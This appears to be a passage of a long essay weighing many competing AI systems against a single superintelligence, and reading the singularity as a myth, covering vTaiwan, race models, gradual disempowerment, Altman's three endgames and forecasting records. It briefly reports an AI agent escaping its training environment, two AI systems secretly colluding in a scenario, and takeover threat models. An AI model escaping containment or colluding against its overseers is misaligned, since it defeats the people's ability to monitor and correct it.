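Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016, wrote a short poem in place of a job description. In it, Tang answers the technology industry's slogans one by one. When people hear that the singularity is near, Tang asks them to remember that the plurality is here. The reply works better in Mandarin, where the word for "digital" can also mean "several", so Tang was in a sense also the minister for plurality.

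In 2024 Tang and Weyl published *Plurality*, a book they wrote with a community of volunteers and released free of copyright. They define plurality as technology for collaboration across social difference. They oppose what they call technocracy, in which AI produces abundance and the people who run it share out the proceeds, and a libertarian vision in which cryptography and markets let individuals escape from governments. Tang and Weyl think both visions make democratic institutions seem unnecessary. Their pluralism therefore requires a good deal of organisation, and giving each person a powerful machine would not be enough to achieve it.

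Taiwan's dispute over Uber is the best-known case of how this can work. Uber let drivers without taxi licences carry passengers in their own cars, and taxi drivers protested. In 2015 the question went to vTaiwan, a process that volunteers ran together with officials. For about four weeks, anyone could read short statements about the dispute online and click to agree, disagree or pass. People could add statements but not reply to anyone else's, which removed much of the reward for being rude.

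The software, Polis, places people who vote alike in the same group. At first it showed one camp for Uber and another against it. Participants then wrote statements that might win votes from both camps and finished with a handful that almost everyone accepted, on matters such as insurance, vehicle registration and equal treatment for Uber and the taxi companies.

Grouping voters can change which statement ranks first. Suppose there is a camp of 900 people and a camp of 100. One statement is divisive, with support from 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, for 820 votes. Another has 80% support in both, for 800 votes. A simple count ranks the divisive statement first. Polis later adopted a score that multiplies the support in each group, which ranks the shared statement first, with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 against 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

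Officials took the shared statements into a public meeting with Uber and the taxi industry. In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi that passengers could book through an app and that did not have to be yellow. Uber kept running its old service, the government raised the fines, and Uber suspended operations in February 2017. It returned two months later, working with licensed rental-car companies.

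Through the online discussion, participants found terms that most people could accept, and the state, which could impose fines, enforced them. The volunteers, whom officials were free to ignore, could not have enforced them. The case is good evidence that software can help opponents find common ground. But the worst possible outcome in Taiwan was a bad taxi law, so the case is not evidence that many powerful AI systems would be safe.

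### What many systems could protect against

People who think many systems would be safer worry most about having only one chance. If the builders of a single superintelligence get its goals slightly wrong, no comparable system exists to notice the mistake or resist it. With several, it is more likely that at least one is on people's side. Humans far too weak to defeat a superintelligence by themselves might still decide the outcome of a conflict between two.

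Engineers already use this idea inside computers. An operating-system core called seL4 keeps programs apart and gives each one access only to what it needs. In a test for DARPA, the American defence research agency, professional attackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not reach the flight controls. Barriers designed into the system kept the helicopter safe. Without them, having many programs would only have given the attackers more places to start.

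The argument from tyranny draws on history. Some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century happened under governments that nobody inside the country could check, and societies with many centres of power have generally recovered better from their mistakes. Runaway AI is still largely a matter of thought experiments, so some pluralists conclude that anyone who wants a single controlling AI carries the burden of proof. The historical record is a strong argument against trusting one ruler, but it doesn't show that every dangerous capability becomes safer when more people have it, and hardly anyone thinks that private ownership of many kinds of nuclear weapons would make the world more resilient.

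Wider access does help defenders against some threats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed one example in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview published by the podcast Cheeky Pint in October 2026. AI models had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Altman said that people had not really used the models to go through all that code, and that he expected many more such discoveries. If more defenders can search, they will find the remaining flaws sooner. Attackers can search too, so the benefit depends on how fast the owners of millions of websites install the repairs.

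### What many systems could make worse

Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes, in which there are several powerful actors and none can overrule all the others. He did not find them reassuring, partly because of the race that would precede them. In 2013 he, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a simple model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and decides how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down. Only the winner's system matters, and a disaster is more likely if the winner took less care.

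In that model, extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners improves a team's chances of winning more than skill does. Information about the teams' progress can also increase the danger, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. If this holds for real companies, public rankings and shared progress reports could make a race more dangerous, even though both sound like safety measures.

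Pluralists can reply that the winner of a race may be careless too, and that once it has no rivals, nobody outside can expose its carelessness. Companies also don't always give in to competitive pressure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of one such case. In September an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This shows that a company can slow down despite competition, even though it expects to lose ground by doing so.

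Wider access to dangerous models is a separate problem. Suppose each organisation with such a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting someone use it for mass murder. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 0.03% with three organisations and 63% with 10,000. Real organisations are not independent and their risks differ, but even a very small chance of misuse adds up quickly when enough people have access.

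Having systems check one another works only if they don't collude. In *AI 2027*, just two systems, one American and one Chinese, make a secret bargain. Designers can make collusion harder by using unrelated models and keeping them from communicating. But models from different companies may still be related. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues studied came from many companies, and all leaned towards the same values.

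### How many bad systems it takes

Much of this argument depends on how many systems have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe for people. Suppose each superintelligence has an independent 10% chance of turning against humanity.

| Number of systems | One bad system is enough | Most must be bad | All must be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

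Opponents of the plural vision tend to have the second column in mind, while its supporters are thinking of one of the other two. Both can be right about different threats. One system that designs and releases a new disease could kill millions before friendly systems, however many there were, produced a vaccine. But a system that tried to take over a government would have to get past all the other systems defending that government.

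The figures also assume that each system stays as safe when more are added, which is false if the argument about races is right. If competition between five builders raised each system's chance of being bad from 10% to 20%, the risk in the "most must be bad" column would be 5.8%, still below the 10% for one careful builder. If it raised that chance to 30%, the risk would be 16%, and the single builder would be safer. If all the systems share the same flaw, their number makes no difference and every entry goes back to 10%.

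Nobody can put real numbers in this table, but it does suggest that advocates of many systems should worry most about weapons a single attacker can use, and that advocates of a single system should explain why its builder would be unusually careful.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose out in a world with many AI systems even if none of the systems ever attacks them. Bostrom's chapter compares human workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. If a digital worker does a job for a dollar an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more for the same job. Digital workers can also be copied whenever they earn more than they cost to run, which lowers their price further.

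Unlike horses, people can own things. If machines do nearly all the work, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines, the land and the patents, and in a much bigger economy even small shareholders could be rich. But most people have few investments, and keeping any would depend on laws that somebody has to keep enforcing.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published in January 2025, argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, each institution loses a practical reason to serve people's interests, even if no AI system plots against them. A company that keeps more humans in charge than its competitors do may lose business, and governments may fear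 falling behind neighbouring states.

Oil-rich states are a rough precedent. A government that gets its money from oil can manage without taxing its citizens, and several such governments have felt little need to consult them. Norway avoided this outcome, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil.

Kulveit and colleagues also think the losses would reinforce one another. If people earn less, they have less money to influence politics, which makes it harder for them to pass laws that protect their income. Ordinary remedies such as taxes, public ownership of shares and rules that reserve certain decisions for people could work, but voters would need to adopt them while they still had enough power to do so.

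This is the most serious objection to competition between AI systems, because it holds even if every system does what its owner asks. It is a weaker argument for having a single system. A dictator today has to keep generals, police and engineers loyal, but a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would not need any of them. A single ruling system could protect people from losing their influence to competition only if it had that goal and kept it. Choosing many systems now may also not be permanent, since Bostrom thought a multipolar world might later turn into a singleton.

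### Several builders under common rules

Several developers could compete under rules that bind them all, a middle course between one controlling system and unrestricted competition. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people.

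According to Constantin, the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The essay does not say what level that would be, who would check the developers, or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

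OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is easy to compute when everyone uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way. But it does not measure what tools a model has or how many copies of it are running. A million copies have the same perplexity as one, so a limit based on perplexity would restrain a single very capable system much more than a large number of less capable ones.

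Shared rules are the best available answer to the argument about races, because a company can be careful without falling behind if its rivals must be careful too. They do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, since safe and well-behaved systems can still replace workers. A body strong enough to enforce the rules everywhere would also be close to a singleton itself, as would one enforcing a treaty banning superintelligence.

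### Altman's three endgames

OpenAI has been discussing these alternatives internally. In mid-October 2026, Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The details came from two unnamed people who knew what he said, and other outlets have relayed them.

Under the plan Altman prefers, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the most advanced developers and enforce safety standards. He called another the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who once proposed an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The main AI laboratories would merge, or pass their work through one institution, which would supply models to the countries taking part. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating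 all rivals* (2026) quotes him as saying "Obviously I think that one's terrible" about the "Eliezer plan", which he named after Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that plan, one company achieves recursive self-improvement, becomes overwhelmingly rich, and uses its wealth to deny everyone else computing power, or, as Altman put it, to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

The two names are a little unfair. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky mentioned burning all GPUs in a 2022 essay to illustrate how drastic an action would have to be to stop others from building a dangerous superintelligence. He said in the essay that he was not proposing it. Hassabis's current proposal is also much milder than a merger. In July he suggested an American standards body to which companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before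 release.

Only the international agency clearly leaves several independent developers in place. The merger would end the race by removing the competitors and would put the most advanced AI under one management. Member governments might check that management, much as CERN's members oversee CERN, but a country outside the merger would face a single supplier. The company that melts its rivals' chips would be close to Bostrom's singleton.

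The nuclear comparison is partly encouraging. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and in 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that an AI agency could track computing power and energy use in a similar way. But the atomic agency can't stop a state from leaving the treaty that requires inspections. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that left an AI agreement might need less time to build what the agreement restricted, particularly if better software kept reducing the number of chips required.

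Altman told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which plan to promote, and that it must not lose ground to its competitors in the meantime. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, another Chinese account of the report, adds that Altman included the one-company plan only for completeness, and that some employees heard it as a dig at Anthropic, whose founders have old connections with Yudkowsky.

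If every company reasons as Altman does about losing ground, each will keep racing until the rest have agreed to stop, which makes the plan he prefers harder to reach. A modest version of that plan is under way. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards authority around the end of the year, which would support independent evaluators working inside the companies. They have not yet agreed whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others.

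### A trillion slightly superhuman AIs

Ten days after that report, Altman gave a different kind of answer, based on politics. In the Cheeky Pint interview, he said he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than a single one with an IQ of a trillion (Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*). He thinks society is remarkably robust, despite its flaws, because many people work together and keep one another in check. He used to fear that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, and he now finds teams of agents that compete and check each other more promising.

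Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, has held this view for longer than Altman has. In 2024 he wrote that with billions of AIs, any one of them would be as unlikely to take over the world as any one human. But humans can't copy themselves, and no human has been able to run a million identical, tireless followers. People also keep one another in check because most are roughly equal in strength and need each other's cooperation.

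A trillion AIs would be about 125 for every person alive. If they were all slightly more capable than people, they might keep one another in check very well and still leave humans with little to do, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If they were all copies of GPT under OpenAI's control, the company would be a single point of failure.

Altman did not claim that having many AI systems would be enough to make AI safe. According to Parekh, he said that closed environments work up to a point and that monitoring models' internal activity works somewhat beyond that, but that people will eventually need real confidence that the models want humans to stay in control.

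### What a leading company gains

OpenAI could benefit from several of these futures. ThePrint lists among the company's goals a personal artificial general intelligence for everyone on Earth, so a world with a trillion AIs might also be a world with billions of OpenAI customers. Common rules could help it too, since a rich company can pay for inspections that would ruin a small one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have objected to strict regulation on roughly these grounds. But they have their own interests, since Meta is trying to catch up with the leaders and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI. A limit on capability would even help whichever companies were behind, because the leader would have to stop at the limit while they caught up.

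None of this makes the arguments wrong. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth and colleagues, lists Microsoft posts for three of its seven authors on its title page, but it also uses Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as its worst example. A better test of a company's commitment is whether it accepts the parts of the plural vision that go against its interests, such as letting outsiders run its best models or giving a public body the power to stop its training.

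Altman's statements are hard to reconcile. According to 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of a July interview, he described the central struggle of the age as AI authoritarianism against freedom and said that people who traded liberty for safety have always lost out in the long run. In August he told another interviewer that fear of AI escaping control could lead people to hand it to a few guardians. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By November Altman wanted agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, which would trade some liberty for safety. He may have changed his mind after the escape in September.

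OpenAI has released two open-weight models, but Wheatley notes that its most powerful ones remain closed. The company is also trying to build an automated AI researcher, and its *built for broad benefit* says AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. If OpenAI kept such a researcher to itself, it could gain the kind of lead that Altman says nobody should have, whereas letting outsiders use it would help rivals keep up.

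## The singularity read as a myth

Altman's three endgames are policy proposals, but each is also a short story about how the world turns out. Scholars of religion and the media have long studied the singularity as a story, and many call it a myth. Some mean that it is false, but others use the word in a sense that would still apply if a superintelligence arrived next year.

### Two meanings of "myth"

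In everyday English, a myth is a false belief, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains. Scholars of religion usually mean a story that a group shares and lives by, whether or not it is true, and they ask what the story does for the group. The Canadian sociologist Vincent Mosco applied this sense to computers in his 2004 book *The Digital Sublime*. According to IFTF's review of the book, he borrowed the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's line that myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead".

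*From Here to Banality* (Mosco, 2002) collects promises made about earlier inventions. In 1858 a British ambassador toasted the telegraph for promoting peace throughout the world. Guglielmo Marconi thought radio offered the only real hope of making peace permanent. The *New Republic* magazine expected radio to free voters from "political middlemen", but by 1927 it complained that radio could be used for propaganda as easily as the aeroplane for bombing. Later, a Washington think tank recommended cable television as a cure for the urban riots of the 1960s.

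The engineers in these cases mostly delivered. Telegraph messages crossed the Atlantic, and radio reached millions of homes. The promises that failed were about how people would behave once they had the machines. Mosco also observes that electricity was most powerful after it had become too familiar to inspire awe. A myth about a technology can therefore be right about what the machine will do and wrong that it will bring world peace, which is a good reason to check singularity writers' predictions about computers separately from their predictions about human happiness.

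Mosco did not always keep the two meanings apart. *Mosco and Myth* (2021), a blog post about a chapter of his 2017 book, points out that he uses "myth" to mean a false belief when he lists the failed promises about the telegraph and radio. The post also says that Mosco's own warning follows an apocalyptic pattern, in which big technology companies turn people into data and products while the ways of escape shrink. It criticizes him for including the hopeful stories but leaving out the frightening ones, such as *Frankenstein* or the old fear that criminals would use the telegraph to crash the American economy.

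Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, define a technological myth by how widely it spreads through a culture. They find five beliefs in the myth of the thinking machine:

1. Thinking is calculation with symbols.
2. The brain is equivalent to a computer.
3. People can build a thinking machine in the near future.
4. Computer scientists are the heroes who are about to do it.
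5. Computers will surpass people in every field and transform society.

Ballatore and Natale think people have argued constantly about whether anyone can build a thinking machine. The usual history of AI as a series of summers and winters, in which enthusiasm and funding rise and then collapse, misses this, in their view. The question is still open, so believers and sceptics keep returning to it, and every dispute brings the idea new attention. When a Google engineer said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, his claim and Google's denial both kept people talking about it. Ballatore and Natale compare AI with parapsychology, where the sociologist David Hess found that believers also present themselves as sceptics, because they doubt the scientific establishment.

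This explains how the idea survived its bad decades. But in Ballatore and Natale's account, both failures and successes keep the myth alive, so its survival isn't evidence about whether the machine is possible. They say they are agnostic about that, yet they conclude that hopes of human-level AI are "still likely to be disappointed", a forecast that nothing in their history of the controversy supports. The first of the five beliefs they identify has also largely disappeared from the myth. Today's neural networks don't work by applying rules to symbols, and enthusiasts are as hopeful as ever.

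### The parts of the story

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison between AI and religious prophecy. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: a feeling of alienation in this world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI. Other critics add a superior mind and a few people who see the change coming. Together, the parts look like this:

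| Part | Ancient apocalypse | Hopeful singularity | Feared singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed present | Evil rules and good people suffer | Brains are slow and bodies die | People are building what they can't control |
| A coming break | God will soon end this age | Machines will soon pass human intelligence | The same |
| A transcendent mind | God | A superintelligence that people can join | A superintelligence with its own aims |
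| The outcome | The saved live for ever | Minds live for ever as software | Humanity dies or loses control |
| Those who foresee it | Prophets | Inventors and futurists | Researchers who raise the alarm |

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) relies mainly on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose books have close parallels with religion. Moravec thinks the loss of knowledge is the worst thing about dying. Both men expect people to copy their minds into machines and simulations to become good enough to bring back the dead. Kurzweil hopes to do this for his father, who died in 1970. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and that he expects an AI to send tiny robots to the grave to collect DNA. Kurzweil's own words support Geraci's religious reading, since he has called his work a "spiritual quest" and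 written about the need for a new religion.

Vinge and Good fit this reading less well. Vinge did not promise a heaven, and Good's intelligence explosion does not depend on anyone's mind surviving it. Kevin Warwick, one of the writers Geraci discusses, is also an imperfect fit, because he expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

It is also unclear how many people who build the machines believe any of this. In a survey that Geraci ran through robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, though they may not have believed what they read. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the claims before. He accepts that most robotics research does not depend on them. His claim is about how the public thinks of robots, and the story has lasted there. *The AI Apocalypse*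 (Thelot, 2026) still describes a dream in which technology will fix a broken world, an imperfect body and a limited mind.

### Rapture, Adam and the company that never dies

The critics' favourite phrase for the singularity, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Some evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) observes that people have used the phrase to mock the singularity ever since the novel came out. People who use it this way tend to forget that the superhuman minds in the novel are real. They live on Jupiter, and the characters have to decide what to do about them.

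The historian David Noble argued in the 1990s that the link between technology and salvation was much older than computers. Geraci cites his view that Western technology often developed through religious projects. Some inventors were preparing for Christ's thousand-year reign on Earth, and others hoped to recover the perfection that Adam lost. This history helps explain why people who build machines so readily promise salvation. But a religious motive is no reason to think a machine will fail, since watermills that monks built for the glory of God still ground corn.

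In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia uses "myth" mostly in the everyday sense. He thinks the singularity is fiction presented as science, and he compares technology leaders who warn about the AI they are building to firefighters who start fires. In *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, Ben-Ari (2017), an admiring reader, was struck by Ganascia's parallel between the singularity and the monotheistic religions, with their belief in a better world. Ben-Ari also complains that the forecasts leave out wars, famines and global warming, any of which could interrupt progress. That objection is more useful than the parallel because people can check it against events. It applies to forecasts based on a smooth curve to 2045, but not to Chalmers's version of the argument, which already allows for such interruptions.

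Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, focuses more on the companies. A corporation is legally a person, but it can outlive everyone who works for it. Davis argues that technology executives want the same longevity, and that general AI would let them keep their minds, wealth and power in a network for ever. He calls the result "the singular god of corporate capital". In this reading, the talk of evolution and destiny hides a transfer of authority from elected governments to companies.

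As evidence, Davis cites Calico, a company that Google's parent funds to "solve" death, the investor Peter Thiel's interest in freezing the dead, and plans for artificial islands outside any state's territory. These examples show that some very rich people want to live much longer and to escape governments, but not that this wish directs AI research, since companies have the simpler motive of selling the product. Davis also gets some facts wrong. He mentions Google barges that could stay in international waters for years, but Google had planned them as floating showrooms and soon gave them up. He also says von Neumann introduced the word "singularity" in 1958, a year after von Neumann died. Davis's question about who would get to become immortal is still a good one, and it doesn't depend on his theory of executives' desires.

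### Why the story prefers one mind

In the apocalypses that Geraci describes, one God carries out one plan and establishes one kingdom. A single superintelligence fits easily into that role because it can have a goal, make a decision and arrive on a particular day. In Bostrom's example, someone tells a superintelligence to collect paperclips and it turns the world into a paperclip factory. The story is short because it involves one mind with one instruction. A version with forty systems under different owners would have to include contracts, lawsuits and export controls, and it might never reach an ending.

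Films show the same preference. Many of Goode's examples have one machine mind as the enemy: HAL in *2001*, Skynet in *The Terminator*, the hive mind in *The Matrix*. *Her* is an exception, because its AI outgrows her human partner and joins a crowd of other AIs, and no battle for the world follows. Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) presents a singular vision even though several Machines run the world's economy, because the Machines all pursue one aim and nobody can overrule them. Earlier machines helped to design them over ten generations, so no technician can check them, and they quietly move their opponents out of the way.

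Kurzweil's version starts with many enhanced people but also moves towards unity. He expects intelligence to spread into the matter around it until, in his phrase, the universe wakes up. This picture of one enormous mind at the end of history is closer to the religious template than anything in Good's paper.

Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that the preference is partly cultural. In Shinto, spiritual power is present in many things, including trees, rivers and manufactured objects. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for the first industrial robots in Japanese factories. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, although he said no one could be sure they would ever be conscious. In these traditions many machines can share in the sacred, and none has to become supreme. Geraci warns that scholars would need much more evidence before generalising about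 how religion affects robotics.

A single superintelligence makes a better story than many, so people will hear about it more often than its probability warrants. How familiar or vivid the idea feels is therefore poor evidence that it will happen. The arguments about whether a leading project could pull away from its rivals depend on doubling times, copying and chips, not on the story's appeal.

### The myth of the balance that keeps itself

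People who expect many AI systems to hold one another in check also have an old story, in which selfish actors compete and restrain one another, and the result is good although nobody planned it. Its best-known versions are Adam Smith's invisible hand for markets and the American founders' checks and balances for government. Mosco counts belief in the "magic of the market" among the consequences of myths about cyberspace. The story shares some elements with the singularity: too much power at the centre, a new network that will soon break it up, and harmony afterwards, though without a ruler.

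Promoters of radio told this story. Amateurs and educators expected to share the airwaves, but the armed forces and then large companies took most of them, and advertising paid for the programmes. Lee de Forest, whose vacuum tube had made broadcasting possible, complained to American broadcasters in 1946 that they had sent his child, radio, out "in rags of ragtime" to collect money. By then he had put his hopes in television, which he had once expected to offer quiet tours of art galleries.

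Markets and republics do often keep power divided, so this myth is partly true. But it also assumes that the balance lasts without upkeep, which is doubtful. The Roman republic had two consuls who could block each other, and it still ended under one emperor. Modern markets need courts and competition law to stop successful firms from buying their rivals. Altman comes close to the myth when he expects a trillion slightly superhuman AIs to keep one another in check much as people do. Tang and Weyl are further from it, since their kind of plurality takes constant organising. Readers in market democracies may find the plural myth harder to notice because they already describe their own societies this way.

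### What a likeness to religion proves

A claim can resemble a religious belief and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe without a beginning, thought the idea owed too much to religion. In the 1960s radio astronomers found the radiation that such a beginning would have left behind, and most physicists accepted it. The measurement did not depend on Lemaître's faith or on the idea's likeness to Genesis. Similarly, nuclear war would fit most of the apocalyptic template, but existing weapons make it possible.

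A forecaster's motives matter when the only evidence for a forecast is the forecaster's word. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of predicting a singularity if one is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The prediction then multiplies the odds of a singularity by four. But if the forecaster longs for immortality and has an 80% chance of predicting one either way, the prediction leaves the odds unchanged and so is not evidence. Kurzweil's hope of seeing his father again is a reason to give little weight to his confidence, but not a reason to discount his data on computer prices, which anyone can check. The same test applies to critics, some of whom would find a world without superintelligence more comfortable.

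The record of failed dates gives Davis a better argument than the likeness alone. He notes that people have predicted human-level machines since the 1940s, first for the 1960s and then repeatedly for about two decades ahead. He compares this with Harold Camping, an American preacher who announced that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and, when it didn't, moved the date to October. But Camping was one man correcting his own calculation, whereas the AI dates come from many people using different methods. Kurzweil, for one, has kept his date of 2029 since 1999. Many inventions that eventually worked, such as powered flight, also had a long list of failed dates. The record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it can't show that human-level machines will never be built.

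### Telling a forecast from a story

Goode calls the singularity "as much prophecy as prediction", and he thinks the prophecy depends on repeating that the singularity is inevitable. In a 2010 television documentary, the physicist Michio Kaku told viewers that most experts agreed it was inevitable. But according to Geraci, most contributors to a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought it was very distant or impossible. Goode finds the same sense of inevitability in people who fear the singularity. He thinks the public needs vivid stories to take an interest in such a technical subject, so he doesn't want to get rid of them. Readers still need a way to tell which parts of these stories are forecasts.

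Three questions help distinguish a forecast from a myth. Has the writer described a mechanism that others can examine? Is there a date after which the claim would be false? And when a claim does fail, does the writer change the method as well as the date? A date is not enough by itself, since Camping gave two but never had a mechanism that anyone outside his faith could test.

| | Mechanism | Date that can fail | Response to error |
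|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines that design better machines | By 1978, then by 2000 | Kept the mechanism, but came to fear the result |
| Vinge | Good's loop, plus routes through networks and people | 2005 to 2030 | Softened his claim and described how he could be wrong |
| Kurzweil | Tools that help to build better tools | 2029, 2045 and many others | Narrowed his law, but often defends his misses |

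Good wrote in 1962 that a computer able to design better computers would probably exist by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In a 1965 paper, he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Both predictions were wrong, which counts in his favour here because it shows they were testable. He opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. According to the writer James Barrat, Good suggested in 1998 replacing "survival" with "extinction".

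Vinge anticipated the comparison with religion. In his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, people wake in the far future to find that everyone else has vanished, perhaps in a singularity, much as in the Rapture. In the afterword he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 coincided with what he considered objective evidence. His dates and warning signs meet all the criteria, but his strongest claim, that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable, does not, because it is compatible with almost anything that might happen.

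Kurzweil's claims have to be judged one at a time. His forecasts about computing come with a mechanism, a formula and dates, but his forecasts about ageing look more like Camping's. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty. That didn't happen, and in 2024 he told an audience in Texas that by 2029 diligent people would gain back a year of life for every year that passed. He has also made a claim that no observation could count against, which is that a simulation of his father could be more like his father than the man himself would be if he had lived.

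*AI 2027* does better on the last question than any of the three. Lifland and Kokotajlo filled their scenario with predictions that could be proved wrong, graded them within a year, and reported that measurable progress was slower than they had forecast. They calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027.

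### Sceptics with dates

People who dismiss the singularity make forecasts too. Most of the *IEEE Spectrum* contributors in 2008 accepted that a computer could in principle equal the brain but thought this was centuries away. That forecast can't fail in their lifetimes. More recent doubters gave nearer dates, some of which have passed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public expected far too little progress, as did superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast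 well.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most other forecasters on all three. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast this kind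 of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that the future would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. If a model's score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%, but it looks like almost nothing.

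These results badly weaken the argument that AI forecasts are a myth because the dates always slip, since the events in this period came earlier than forecast. But the misses are not independent, because a forecaster who underestimated the general pace of AI would be wrong in the same direction on all three lines of the table. The three lines are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The tests also cover mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest.

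None of these forecasts was about immortality, an intelligence explosion or a single ruling mind, so Todd's scores can't confirm those parts of the story. Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would cause no large change in GDP or employment by now. So far this resembles Mosco's history of the telegraph, which worked but changed daily life much less than its admirers had promised. But 18 months is a short time in which to look for changes that may take decades.

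## How the singularity story shapes what people expect and do

A forecast about AI can change how AI develops, because investors, engineers and governments act on it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described an extreme case, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers of a healthy bank believe it is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Performativity is a broader idea, the power of a description or forecast to help bring about what it describes. The standard example is a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed widely from the formula's. Traders then began carrying printed sheets of its prices and buying whatever looked cheap by comparison, and within a few years the market fitted the formula well. After the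 crash of 1987 the fit got worse again. (Merton's son, an economist, helped to develop the formula.)

### From promise to requirement

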